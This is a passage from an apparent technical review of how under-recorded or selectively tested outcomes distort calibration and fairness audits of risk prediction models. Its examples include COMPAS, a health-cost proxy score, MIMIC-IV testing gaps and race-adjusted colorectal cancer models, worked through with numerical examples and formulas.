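If *s* is the same for everyone, it cancels when an analyst divides one group's O\*/E by another's. Suppose the true O/Es are 1.40 and 1.00. With *s* at 0.7, the recorded ratios are 0.98 and 0.70, and the first is still 1.4 times the second. The analyst can tell that the model under-predicts the first group relative to the second, but not that it under-predicts the first group in absolute terms.

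Differences between intercepts or slopes are less reliable. The model is exactly right for both groups in the table, where *s* is again 0.7.

| Predicted risks in the group | O\*/E | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for 800 people, 30% for 200 | 0.70 | −0.43 | 0.95 |
| 30% for 500 people, 70% for 500 | 0.70 | −0.73 | 0.76 |

An auditor comparing slopes would suspect overfitting in the higher-risk group, and one comparing intercepts would think the model over-predicted risk more in that group. Both differences arise only because the event is more common there.

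### Unequal recording between groups

When recording sensitivity differs between groups A and B, it no longer cancels:

(O\*/E in A) / (O\*/E in B) = (s_A/s_B) × (O/E in A) / (O/E in B).

Such differences can be large. Kar and colleagues compared two groups of patients whose records held 60% and 28% of their heart attacks and strokes. If two social groups differed this much, a correct model would have an O\*/E of 0.60 in one and 0.28 in the other. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) cites an estimate that doctors diagnose only about 25% of true cases of intimate partner violence, and that this share varies between racial groups.

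The formula also gives the difference in recording needed to explain a disparity by itself. If one group's O\*/E is 1.3 times another's, unequal recording explains the whole disparity only if that group's events are 1.3 times as likely to be recorded. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) derives a similar rule for risk ratios. An analyst who can rule out a recording gap that large can conclude that at least part of the disparity is real.

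In the worked population, the records hold all 860 events in the majority group but only 100 of the 140 in the minority group.

| Group | Predicted events | Recorded events | O\*/E | True O/E | True O/E after multiplying all predictions by 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 860 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Minority | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 960 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

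In the recorded data, the minority group has a perfect ratio of 1 and the model appears to over-predict slightly for the majority, but the only serious error is under-prediction for the minority. The 95% interval for the minority's O\*/E runs from about 0.82 to 1.22, which excludes the true value of 1.40. With ten times as many people, the interval would run from 0.94 to 1.06, even further from the true value.

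An analyst who sees 960 recorded events against 1,000 predicted might multiply every prediction by 0.96, which would worsen the underprediction for the minority group. The group's predicted total would fall from 100 to 96, and its true O/E would rise from 1.40 to 1.46 (140/96). Correcting each group separately would avoid this, but it would leave the minority group's predictions unchanged because the group's recorded O/E is already 1.00.

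The calibration intercept and slope don't reveal the problem either. The minority group's recorded intercept is 0, but its true intercept is 0.44 if the predictions are the earlier mix of 5% and 30%. If the model under-predicts everyone's odds by the same factor and recording sensitivity is the same at both risk levels, the recorded slope is 0.93. With only 100 events, chance could easily explain that difference from 1.

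### Recording that varies with risk

Doctors often do more tests on patients who look likely to be ill, and people who see doctors frequently have more chances to have an event recorded. Recording sensitivity can therefore rise with predicted risk, which steepens the calibration slope.

Suppose a correct model predicts 2% for some people and 20% for others, and the data hold 40% of events at the lower risk and 80% at the higher. The recorded rates are 0.8% and 16%, and the slope is

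[logit(0.16) − logit(0.008)] / [logit(0.20) − logit(0.02)] = 3.16/2.51 = 1.26.

An analyst would conclude that the predictions are too close together and that the model under-predicts risk for high-risk patients relative to the rest. If the two sensitivities were swapped, the slope would be 0.67 and the same correct model would look badly overfitted.

Only a slight rise in sensitivity is needed to push the slope above 1 when events are rare. If log s increases by *k* for each unit of logit p, a correct model's local slope is

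(1 − p + k)/(1 − sp),

and this exceeds 1 when *k* is greater than p(1 − s). At a predicted risk of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.7, the threshold is 0.015. Sensitivity would have to rise only from 0.70 to about 0.71 each time the odds grew 2.7-fold. For rare events, then, the recorded slope depends much more on how recording changes with risk than on how much is missing overall. If recording rises with risk in one group and not in another, their slopes will differ even when the model is right for both.

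Valle and colleagues studied malaria in a rural settlement in the Brazilian Amazon, where 465 people had both a microscope test and a more sensitive genetic test. How well microscopy detected infection depended strongly on how long a person had lived in the region. A model that allowed for this variation identified work gathering forest products as an important risk factor, which an ordinary logistic regression on the microscopy results missed. Valle and colleagues also warn that the direction of bias is hard to predict when errors depend on the predictors.

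### Why the recorded data cannot settle the question

Suppose an analyst has each person's predicted risk, group and recorded outcome, and the recorded rate equals the predicted risk at every level in every group. The model may be correct, with every event in the data. But choose any number *c* below 1 that is at least as large as the highest predicted risk. If the true event rate is p/c and the recording sensitivity is *c*, then the recorded rate is

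c × p/c = p.

The recorded outcomes therefore have the same distribution in both cases, but in the second case the true O/E is 1/c. No ratio, slope, plot or test calculated from these data can distinguish the two cases, even with a larger sample. The table shows both cases for the minority group.

| Predicted risk | Recorded rate | True rate if *s* is 1 | True rate if *s* is 0.714 |
|---|---|---|---|
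| 5% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| O/E for the group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

Because the highest predicted risk here is 30%, *c* could be as low as 0.3, which would make the true O/E 3.3. Allowing sensitivity to vary with risk widens the possibilities further.

O\*/E is a lower limit on the true O/E, because silent negatives can only remove events from the count. If a group's O\*/E is above 1 by more than chance can explain, the model under-predicts that group, however incomplete the records are. An O\*/E of 1 or less doesn't rule out under-prediction.

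Shanmugam and Pierson make the same argument about symptoms and diagnoses. The probability of a diagnosis is the probability of the disease times the probability that doctors detect it, so one can double while the other halves without changing the result. They show that an analyst can still recover how much more common a disease is in one group than another by assuming, among other things, that people with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group. That assumption is awkward for a fairness check, which often tests whether people with the same predictor values have different risks in different groups.

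Assuming a particular shape for the true risks can also make it possible to estimate the sensitivity, *s*. If the true logit is a straight-line function of logit p, the recorded rate levels off at *s* instead of 1 as risk rises, so the recorded rate among people who are almost certain to have the event approximates *s*. *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions* uses this idea to fit a logistic regression with under-recorded outcomes. It warns that the estimates depend on the logistic shape being correct, and that the estimated recording error may depend mostly on people with a risk close to 1 and no recorded event. Most clinical models have few such people in their data. With only two levels of predicted risk, as in the minority group, *s* can't be estimated even if the shape is correct, because two recorded rates can't determine an intercept, a slope and a sensitivity.

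Knowing the true number of events in the whole population helps only if recording is equally complete in every group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate calibration in many subgroups from a sample of known cases and a sample of people with unknown outcomes. The method needs the true overall event rate and treats the known cases as a random sample of all cases. In the worked population, an analyst who knew that 1,000 events had occurred would calculate an overall sensitivity of 0.96. Applying this to the minority group would give 104 events and an O/E of 1.04, still far from 1.40. Separating the two explanations requires outside information about recording in each group, such as data from a linked second source.

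### How few missing events can change a result

COMPAS is a score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its defenders argued that it was fair because black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates, but rearrests don't capture every reoffence. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how many unrecorded reoffences would overturn that finding. They assumed that nobody was arrested for an offence they didn't commit and, for simplicity, that only white defendants had reoffences missing from the data.

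If about 7% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, COMPAS would fail a standard calibration test whatever those defendants' scores, because it would under-predict reoffending by white defendants compared with black defendants. At 4%, whether it failed would depend on their scores. In a test that compares the groups at each score, even fewer hidden reoffenders would be enough for it to fail: 20 at score 8, or 30 if at most about a tenth of reoffenders at any score could be hidden.

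Missing events could also account for an apparent bias. Using sentencing data from Pennsylvania, Fogliato and colleagues built a model that overestimated the rearrest risk of white offenders relative to black offenders. Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded rearrest. If another 1,001 with suitable risk scores had reoffended without being recorded, the model would have passed the calibration test. Recording sensitivity would then be 0.93 for white offenders and 1 for black offenders.

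These calculations place the hidden events where they would change the result most easily, so they show what the data can't rule out, not what probably happened. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) applied a similar worst-case analysis to 14 datasets often used to test fairness methods and found that small errors in the outcome could make the results uninformative. The most sensitive measures were based on predictive parity, which compares event rates among people with the same classification and is therefore close to calibration. On the COMPAS data, the range of possible results narrowed considerably when the researchers assumed that recording depended only on a person's group and true outcome. Evidence on whether *s* varies within a group is therefore useful even if the exact level of *s* is unknown.

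### What false positives change

If data also contain events that didn't happen, the recorded rate becomes

s × m + f × (1 − m),

where *f* is the probability that a person without the event has one recorded. O\*/E is then no longer a lower limit. As Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, point out, an excess of recorded positives can mean either that the predictions are too low or that the people labelling the outcomes report too many positives.

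Even a small *f* matters when events are rare, because it applies to the many people without the event. Luan et al. (2005) cite a study of farm injuries in which 31.1% of injured people had no recorded injury and 1.7% of uninjured people had one. The table shows how these error rates would change each measure for a correct model.

| Predicted and true risk | Recorded rate | O\*/E | O\*/E without false positives |
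|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 5.1% | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 15.1% | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Missed injuries and false positives cancel out at a risk of about 5%. The correct model seems to under-predict below that risk and over-predict above it. In a group of people with risks of either 2% or 20%, the calibration slope is 0.69, compared with 0.97 without the false positives. Recording an injury for 1.7% of uninjured people therefore distorts this group's slope far more than missing 31% of real injuries.

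False positives also distort comparisons between groups that have identical error rates. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example in which 10% of one group and 5% of another have an event, the data record 90% of true events, and 5% of people without the event have one recorded. The recorded rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, so the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.46. A correct model would have an O\*/E of 1.35 in the higher-risk group and 1.85 in the lower-risk group, so it would appear to under-predict more severely in the lower-risk group.

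In the simulated vaccine studies in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the estimated odds ratio was typically within 3% of the true value when sensitivity was equal in both groups and there were no false positives. When just 1% of uninfected people had a false positive, the estimate was typically 8% to 38% too high, depending on the sensitivities and the true effect of the vaccine.

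## Models trained on under-recorded outcomes

Developers often train a model on the same kind of records that auditors later use to test it. When those records miss events, the model learns to predict recorded events, and a check against the same kind of records can't reveal the missing ones.

Suppose developers train a logistic regression on recorded outcomes and include the group indicator G. The balance equation for the minority group becomes

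ΣG(Y\* − p) = 0,

so the model predicts exactly as many events as the records hold. Those are a share *s* of the true events, and therefore

O\*/E = 1 and O/E = 1/s.

In the worked example, a model trained on under-recorded outcomes predicts 860 events for the majority group and 100 for the minority group. The minority group's true O/E is again 1.40.

A flexible model trained on enough data learns the recorded rate, s × m, for each combination of predictors. Its recorded intercept is 0, its recorded slope is 1 and its calibration plot follows the diagonal. The searches described earlier for poorly predicted subgroups would also find none, because they use the same recorded outcomes. If the model predicts 5% and 30% for the two risk levels in the minority group, the true intercept is again 0.44 and the true slope is 1.08.

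In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), as the error in one group's recorded outcomes increased, the model stayed calibrated to those outcomes but its predictions moved further from the true ones. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses diabetes as an example. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes, so doctors have fewer chances to diagnose them. A model can predict those diagnoses accurately and still underestimate how many Black patients have diabetes.

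### When the model cannot tell the groups apart

The true O/E is 1/s only if the model can learn a separate recorded rate for the group. Suppose everyone has a true risk of 14%, and the minority group makes up 10% of the population. The records include every event in the majority group but only 71% of events in the minority group, so the recorded rates are 14% and 10%. A model that can't distinguish the groups predicts the population average for everyone, which is 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 10% = 13.6%.

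This model is almost right for the minority group, with a true O/E of 1.03. But its O\*/E is only 0.74, so an auditor would conclude that it badly over-predicts the group's risk. Adding a group indicator to correct this would lower the minority prediction to 10% and bring O\*/E to 1.00, but it would also raise the true O/E to 1.40, so the model would then under-predict the group's risk.

The majority group's complete records limit underprediction for the minority group here because they make up 90% of the training data. If the groups were the same size, the shared prediction would be 12% and the true O/E would be 1.17 in both.

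*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) used medical images to test whether correctly labelled data can offset missed positives in one group. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of that group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels. The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a model could tell the groups apart. When a model used one rule for both groups, the correctly labelled images largely made up for the wrong labels. In one comparison of the sexes, accuracy fell even for the correctly labelled group. The researchers attribute this to the model learning a separate rule for each sex, with less data for each rule. These results concern accuracy, so they don't show how large the calibration error is.

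Leaving the group indicator out of a model doesn't guarantee this protection, since other predictors often reveal a person's group.

### Why unequal recording breaks sufficiency

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same event rate, whatever their group. It is a weaker condition than requiring calibration within every group, because a model that predicts half the true risk for everyone satisfies it even though all its predictions are too low.

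Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, work out when a score that is sufficient for the recorded outcome is also sufficient for the true outcome. They make two assumptions:

- Recording depends only on a person's group and true outcome. Among people in one group who had the event, for example, older and younger people are equally likely to have it recorded.
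- The recorded outcome carries some information about the true one in every group. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that people with the event must not have the same chance of a recorded event as people without it.

They measure failures of sufficiency with the sufficiency gap. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the average absolute difference between the true event rate in a group and the rate in the whole population, among people with the same score. Their theorem splits that difference into two parts. With silent negatives as the only errors, it reads

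m_g − m = (r_g − r)/s_g + r(1/s_g − 1/s̄).

Here m_g is the true event rate among members of group *g* with a given score, r_g is their recorded rate and s_g is the group's recording sensitivity. The symbols *m*, *r* and s̄ are the same quantities for everyone with that score.

An ordinary audit can detect the first part because it comes from a difference in recorded rates. The second part comes from a difference in recording and remains even when the recorded rates match. Suppose that the recorded rate at a score of 10% is 10% in both groups, and that sensitivity is 1 in the majority group and 0.714 in the minority group. The first part is then zero. The true rates are 10% in the majority group and 14% in the minority group, and the combined rate at that score is 10.4%, so the second part is 3.6 percentage points for the minority group.

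If outcomes are recorded equally well in both groups, the second part is also zero, and a score that is sufficient for the recorded outcome is also sufficient for the true one. A model trained on such records still under-predicts absolute risk in both groups, but by the same factor.

When error rates in the records differ between groups, a score that is fair according to the records is unfair according to the true outcomes. Ordinary training tends to produce such a score unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bound Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved in 2018 also applies to recorded outcomes, so a model that predicts recorded outcomes almost as well as possible must be nearly sufficient for them.

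The theorem calculates s̄ by weighting each group's sensitivity by the group's share of the population. This is exact only if, at every score, each group's share of the people with the event equals its share of the population. In the example, the weighting gives 0.971 instead of the correct 0.962. Comparing the two groups directly avoids the problem, because the ratio of A's true rate to B's is s_B/s_A whenever their recorded rates match.

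Zhang and colleagues note an exception, in which unequal errors cancel out. With silent negatives alone, this occurs only at scores where nobody has the event. False positives make it possible at other scores. Suppose one group's records capture 90% of events and wrongly show an event for 5% of people without one, while another group's records capture 80% and wrongly show one for 7.5%. At a true risk of 20%, both groups have a recorded rate of 22%, so equal recorded rates mean equal true rates there. At any other shared true risk, the recorded rates differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, the exception can therefore hold across a whole model only if true risk is the same at every score, which would make the model useless.

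### The experiment on eight datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested these ideas on four datasets to which they added errors and four that already contained errors. In one version of the added-error test, they hid 75% of high incomes among women in one dataset and 40% of bar exam passes among White applicants in another. In the two datasets with more than two outcome categories, they moved 75% of one group's labels into a neighbouring category. They compared ordinary training with training that added a penalty for failing sufficiency. The penalty estimates how much information a person's group adds about the true outcome once the score is known. Calculating it requires each group's error rates.

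The table gives the sufficiency gap in percentage points, measured against the true outcomes.

| Outcome | Trained on true outcomes | Trained on altered outcomes | Altered outcomes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income band | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Income over $50,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 1.8 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Violent crime band | 4.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Unequal errors widened the gap in every dataset. The gap was 2.9 points when three-quarters of women's high incomes were missing. Even a gap of a few points can mean a large O/E when the outcome is rare.

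The penalty usually reduced the gap. The largest reduction, 7.2 points, came in a version of the test where errors ran in both directions. These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers supplied the correct error rates and used true outcomes to choose between versions of each model. When they estimated the error rates instead, the penalty still generally reduced the gap, but it did less to improve the models' ability to rank people.

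A small gap can also come from a bad model. The smallest gap in the bar exam data, 5.0 points, came from a model with a c-statistic of 0.257, which ranked people far worse than chance.

The four datasets with real errors give the theory much less support. On three of them, which contain toxic comments, clothing photographs and general images, the gap after ordinary training was below one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the errors in these datasets differ little between groups and depend on more than the true outcome. On the fourth, which contains school exam results, the gap was 5.0 points, but a model trained on the true results had the same gap. The test set had only about 170 students, so chance could produce a gap of that size. The experiment confirms that unequal errors can cause the problem, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

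### Cost as a record of illness

The best-known real case is the commercial score behind the synthetic care-management records described earlier. US health systems used it to choose patients for extra help. The score predicted future healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill patients were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined it. Modenesi and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that such tools affected about 200 million people a year in the United States.

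Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors helped decide about those between the 55th and 96th.

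The score was approximately calibrated for cost in both racial groups, so it would have passed a check against cost. It failed when checked against illness, since among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. This happened because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, and so had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Rabinowitz (2020), in *The unintended consequences of population health algorithms*, reports that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17% to over 46%.

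The 26.3% is a relative error. The score predicts costs, so it has no O/E for illness, and the comparison shows only that the score understates Black patients' illness relative to white patients'. Chronic illnesses also enter the records through contact with doctors, so if doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the true disparity is larger than 26.3%.

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same kind of bias in models trained to predict high expenses in a US national survey, so the problem isn't limited to one company's score.

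*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The researchers split cost and chronic illness into high and low at the 55th percentile of each, then calculated how often high cost failed to match high illness. The error rates differed substantially between patients in the programme and patients outside it, probably because people in the programme get more care, which raises their costs even if they are no sicker than others. If so, recording depends on more than race and true illness, contrary to the first assumption of Zhang and colleagues, and the score's past decisions can affect the costs used to train the next score.

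### Arrest as a record of offending

The predictions of a model trained on rearrests reflect how likely the police are to catch someone as well as how likely that person is to reoffend. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. If reoffending follows this pattern, a model calibrated to drug rearrests in both groups has a true O/E more than twice as high for white defendants as for black defendants. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing explains little of the racial difference in arrests. The size of the bias therefore depends on which offences a model covers, and most arrests are for lower-level offences.

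Much smaller differences in recording are enough to change the verdict on COMPAS, as with the earlier figure of 7% hidden white reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues also considered a figure of 12%, which would make the true reoffending rate of white defendants equal to the recorded rate of black defendants. Most ways of distributing these hidden reoffenders across the scores increased the racial differences in false positive and false negative rates that critics of COMPAS had objected to. This counts against the common reply that those differences merely reflect unequal rearrest rates and might disappear if the groups reoffended equally often.

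A model trained on rearrests can still fail a calibration check against rearrests. The Pennsylvania model overestimated white offenders' rearrest risk on new cases, perhaps because the researchers trained it with a penalty on its coefficients. If between 3% and 13% of white offenders had reoffended unnoticed, the model could be correctly calibrated for reoffending. With a lower share it could still overestimate their risk of reoffending, and with a higher share it could underestimate it.

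### Untested patients counted as healthy

A similar problem arises when researchers code untested patients as negative. Chang and colleagues (2022) distinguish disparate censorship from undertesting. Disparate censorship means that one group gets fewer tests overall, which may be reasonable if its members are healthier. Undertesting means that people in one group get fewer tests than people at the same risk in another. If some of the untested people have the disease, the data wrongly record them as negative.

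MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records from Boston, contains evidence of disparate censorship. Across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients, Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison didn't match patients by risk, so it doesn't prove undertesting.

Chang and colleagues then simulated patients for whom a perfect model was possible, hid the disease in some untested patients and trained models on the resulting labels. They measured how well the models ranked patients within each group and between groups. If the groups had the same predictors and the same risks, undertesting one of them caused no difference in performance, because the model couldn't distinguish them. If one group had a higher average risk, undertesting that group caused a difference in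 performance that grew with the number of missed cases. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect. The difference in within-group c-statistics stayed at or below 0.01, even when the records missed nearly all of that group's cases.

Ranking is a poor test for under-recording. If the records hold the same share *s* of events at every level of risk in a group, a model trained on them multiplies all the group's risks by *s*. The order of patients within the group and the group's c-statistic stay the same, but the O/E ratio calculated from true outcomes is 1/*s*.

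*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on O/E by simulating 50,000 patients with a disease that worsens over time. A fifth of the population belonged to a group that was tested less often. At each of ten time points, patients with early disease had a 5% chance of being tested in this group and a 10% chance in the other. Patients with late disease were equally likely to be tested in both groups. A model trained on the resulting diagnoses had an average O/E of 1.34 in the less-tested group.

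They found a larger error in British health records on chronic kidney disease, where patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a key urine test within six months. For patients without diabetes, an ordinary model had an O/E of 1.55. In both cases, the observed total is an estimate of how many diagnoses there would have been if the less-tested group had been tested as often as the other. Even the better-tested group has some undiagnosed disease, so these ratios understate the error relative to the true number of cases. The kidney figure also depends on the researchers' model of how the disease progresses.

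Chang and colleagues warn that a model trained on under-recorded outcomes can make undertesting worse. They don't simulate this feedback loop, but a simple example shows how it could work. Suppose 12% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors have tested everyone in the first group and a random 75% of the second. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 12% for the first group and 9% for the second. If the hospital then tests everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10% and half of everyone else, testing in the second group falls from 75% to 50%.

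The records now show the disease in only 6% of the second group. The model's O\*/E for that group is therefore 0.67, so it appears to over-predict, although its true O/E is 1.33. Retraining lowers the prediction to 6%, which restores O\*/E to 1.00 but raises the true O/E to 2.00. Each update to match the latest records can thus move the model's predictions further from the true rate.

### When a predictor is under-recorded instead

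Records can also lack some of a model's predictors. This can cause under-prediction too, but an ordinary calibration check can detect it if the outcome data are complete.

Suppose 20% of people in both the majority and minority groups have a family history of a cancer, which raises their ten-year risk from 1% to 3%. The average risk is 1.4% in each group. The records include 90% of family histories in the majority group but only 40% in the minority group. Among people with no recorded history, the true risk is 1.05% in the majority group and 1.26% in the minority group, because more of the minority group have an unrecorded history. A model without a group indicator predicts 1.07% for everyone with no recorded history. Its average prediction for the minority group is 1.23%, which gives an O/E of 1.14. The O/E can detect this error because the cancer records don't depend on the family histories.

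The table compares this example with the earlier one in which everyone had a true risk of 14%. It shows the ratios for the minority group before and after developers let the model treat the groups differently.

| Under-recorded data | Model uses group? | O\*/E | True O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Outcome | Yes | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Predictor | No | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Predictor | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

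Including group membership in the model corrects the error caused by an under-recorded predictor, but introduces an error when the outcome is under-recorded. The observed-to-expected ratio calculated from recorded outcomes becomes 1.00 in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which has happened.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, used data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict colorectal cancer within ten years. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though colorectal cancer was slightly more common among them.

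The race-blind model left out race, while the race-adjusted model included it and let the effect of family history differ by race. In the race-blind model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. In the race-adjusted model, it multiplied them by 1.80 for White participants and by 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of White participants.

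The race-blind model under-predicted risk for Black participants and over-predicted it for White participants. The race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both groups. Adjusting for race also raised Black participants' share of the high-risk group (the half with the highest predicted risks) from 66.1% to 74.4%. The two models were almost equally good at ranking people by risk.

Missing family histories probably explain only part of these results. Suppose as many as 20% of Black participants actually had a family history, and that it multiplied their risk by 1.8. Since 5.9% reported one, about 15% of the others would have an unreported history. These unreported histories would lower the apparent effect only from 1.8 to about 1.6, which is well above 1.34, the upper end of the interval for Black participants. They would also raise the risk of those without a reported history by only 12%,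 not 38%. Mistaken reports may contribute, and Zink and colleagues also mention differences in screening, access to care and environment.

The researchers could detect the under-prediction whatever its cause, because they identified cancers from follow-up surveys, state cancer registries and death records, not from the family history question. These sources may also miss cancers. If they miss more among Black participants, the race-blind model under-predicted those participants' risk by more than the data show, and the race-adjusted model may still under-predict it. Zink and colleagues therefore warn that race adjustment may not help when a model learns from a biased outcome.

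Automated tools don't yet reliably separate errors in the model from errors in the outcome data. *KAISEN* includes a diagnostic that attributes a disparity to one or the other. In 48 simulated runs with both kinds of error, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 and to the outcome data in 27, so it never identified both sources. In another 48 runs, the model caused a disparity but the proxy in the audit was misspecified. The diagnostic reported no material disparity in 36 of these runs and attributed the disparity to the outcome data in the other 12.

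## Outcomes that are known to be missing

When some outcomes are flagged as missing, the event count needed for the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is incomplete. The right way to complete it depends on why the outcomes are missing.

### Selective testing

Suppose doctors test 500 people in a group of 1,000 for a disease. The model predicts 70 cases among the tested people and 30 among the untested. The tests find 98 cases. Counting the untested as negative gives an O/E of 98/100, or 0.98, so the model looks accurate. Using only the tested people gives 98/70, or 1.40.

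The O/E of 0.98 is right only if none of the 500 untested people has the disease, so it is the lowest possible value. If all 500 have it, O/E is (98 + 500)/100, or 5.98. Without further assumptions, the true ratio could be anywhere between these two values. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar limits for a different measure, the risk of extreme losses.

Such a wide range is of little use by itself, but the same calculation shows how many of the untested people would need to have the disease to change the conclusion. The model under-predicts for this group if at least three of them have it, and it predicted 30. An O/E of 1.40 would require 42.

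The observed-to-expected ratio among tested people applies to everyone if two conditions hold. Tested and untested people with the same predicted risk must have the same disease rate. The model must also be wrong by the same factor at every level of risk, because doctors usually test a larger share of high-risk people.

Inverse-probability weighting removes the need for the second condition. Each tested person stands in for similar people whom doctors did not test, so someone with a 40% chance of being tested counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5 people. If T is 1 for tested people and π is each person's probability of being tested, the estimated number of cases is

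Σ T × Y/π,

and dividing it by the predicted total for the whole group gives O/E. Suppose the group has the earlier mix of 800 people at a predicted risk of 5% and 200 at 30%, and doctors tested 320 of the first and 180 of the second. The testing probabilities are then 40% and 90%. The table shows three ways in which the 98 cases could be split between the two risk levels.

| Cases found at 5% | Cases found at 30% | O/E, tested people only | Weighted number of cases | Weighted O/E |
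|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82 | 1.40 | 131 | 1.31 |
| 22 | 76 | 1.40 | 139 | 1.39 |
| 44 | 54 | 1.40 | 170 | 1.70 |

In the last row, the model under-predicts only at low risk, where most people went untested, so data from tested people alone understate the problem. The Begg and Greenes method, which *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies to a breast cancer test, gives the same totals by applying the disease rate among tested people to similar untested people. In that row, 44 of the 320 tested people with a predicted risk of 5% have the disease, so the method estimates 66 cases among the 480 untested and 110 in total, the same as 44 × 2.5.

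Real testing decisions depend on many characteristics, so analysts estimate π with a model. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* used a random forest to predict which hospital admissions would have an observed result. Analysts can use the same weights in the logistic regressions for the calibration intercept and slope.

Weighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, testing is unrelated to the outcome and everyone had some chance of being tested (Ulichney and Coston, 2026, *Beyond the Training Distribution*). Researchers can partly check the second assumption from the data, but not the first, and a larger sample doesn't help if the first is false. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, note that for fairness measures in general, selection can cause errors that do not shrink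 as the dataset grows.

If doctors test groups at different rates, the model for π should include group membership. Counting untested people as negative would distort the comparison between groups, just as unequal recording does. Chang and colleagues warn that training on data labelled this way can also make later testing more unequal.

### When doctors know more than the model

Doctors often order a test because of something the model's inputs don't include, such as how a patient describes the pain. Schubert and colleagues show what this does when the inputs cannot reveal some cases of the disease. Among people with identical inputs, let *a* be the chance of testing for those with such a hidden case and *b* the chance for those without one. Then

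odds of a hidden case if tested = overall odds × a/b,

odds of a hidden case if untested = overall odds × (1 − a)/(1 − b).

In the most selective version of their simulation, *a* is 0.815 and *b* is 0.135 for people with the weakest visible signs of disease. If 5% of these people have a hidden case, then 24% of those tested have one, compared with 1% of those untested. For people with the strongest visible signs, *a* and *b* are equal, so hidden cases are equally common among the tested and the untested. A model trained on tested people therefore learns to associate weak signs with hidden disease, although the two are unrelated in the population.

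They found a similar pattern in emergency patients. Three models used electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to predict which catheterised patients would need a stent or bypass operation. Their c-statistics were 0.74 to 0.77 among those patients. Among untested patients, their c-statistics for a major cardiovascular event within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance.

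The change of outcome could explain part of that drop. But models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on an electrocardiogram had c-statistics of 0.68 to 0.71 for the same 30-day events in untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an electrocardiogram, had a c-statistic of 0.31.

These figures concern ranking, but the same mechanism affects O/E. If doctors are good at spotting who is ill, untested people are ill less often than tested people with the same predicted risk, and the O/E of 1.40 is too high for the whole group. If cost or distance keeps ill people away from testing, 1.40 may be too low.

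### Incomplete follow-up

Checking a ten-year risk prediction requires ten years of follow-up, but some people leave a study earlier because they move or change doctors. Statisticians call their outcomes censored. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 people, or 100 events in total. In the first five years, 70 people have the event. Half of the remaining 930 then leave, and 35 of the 465 who stay have the event in the next five years.

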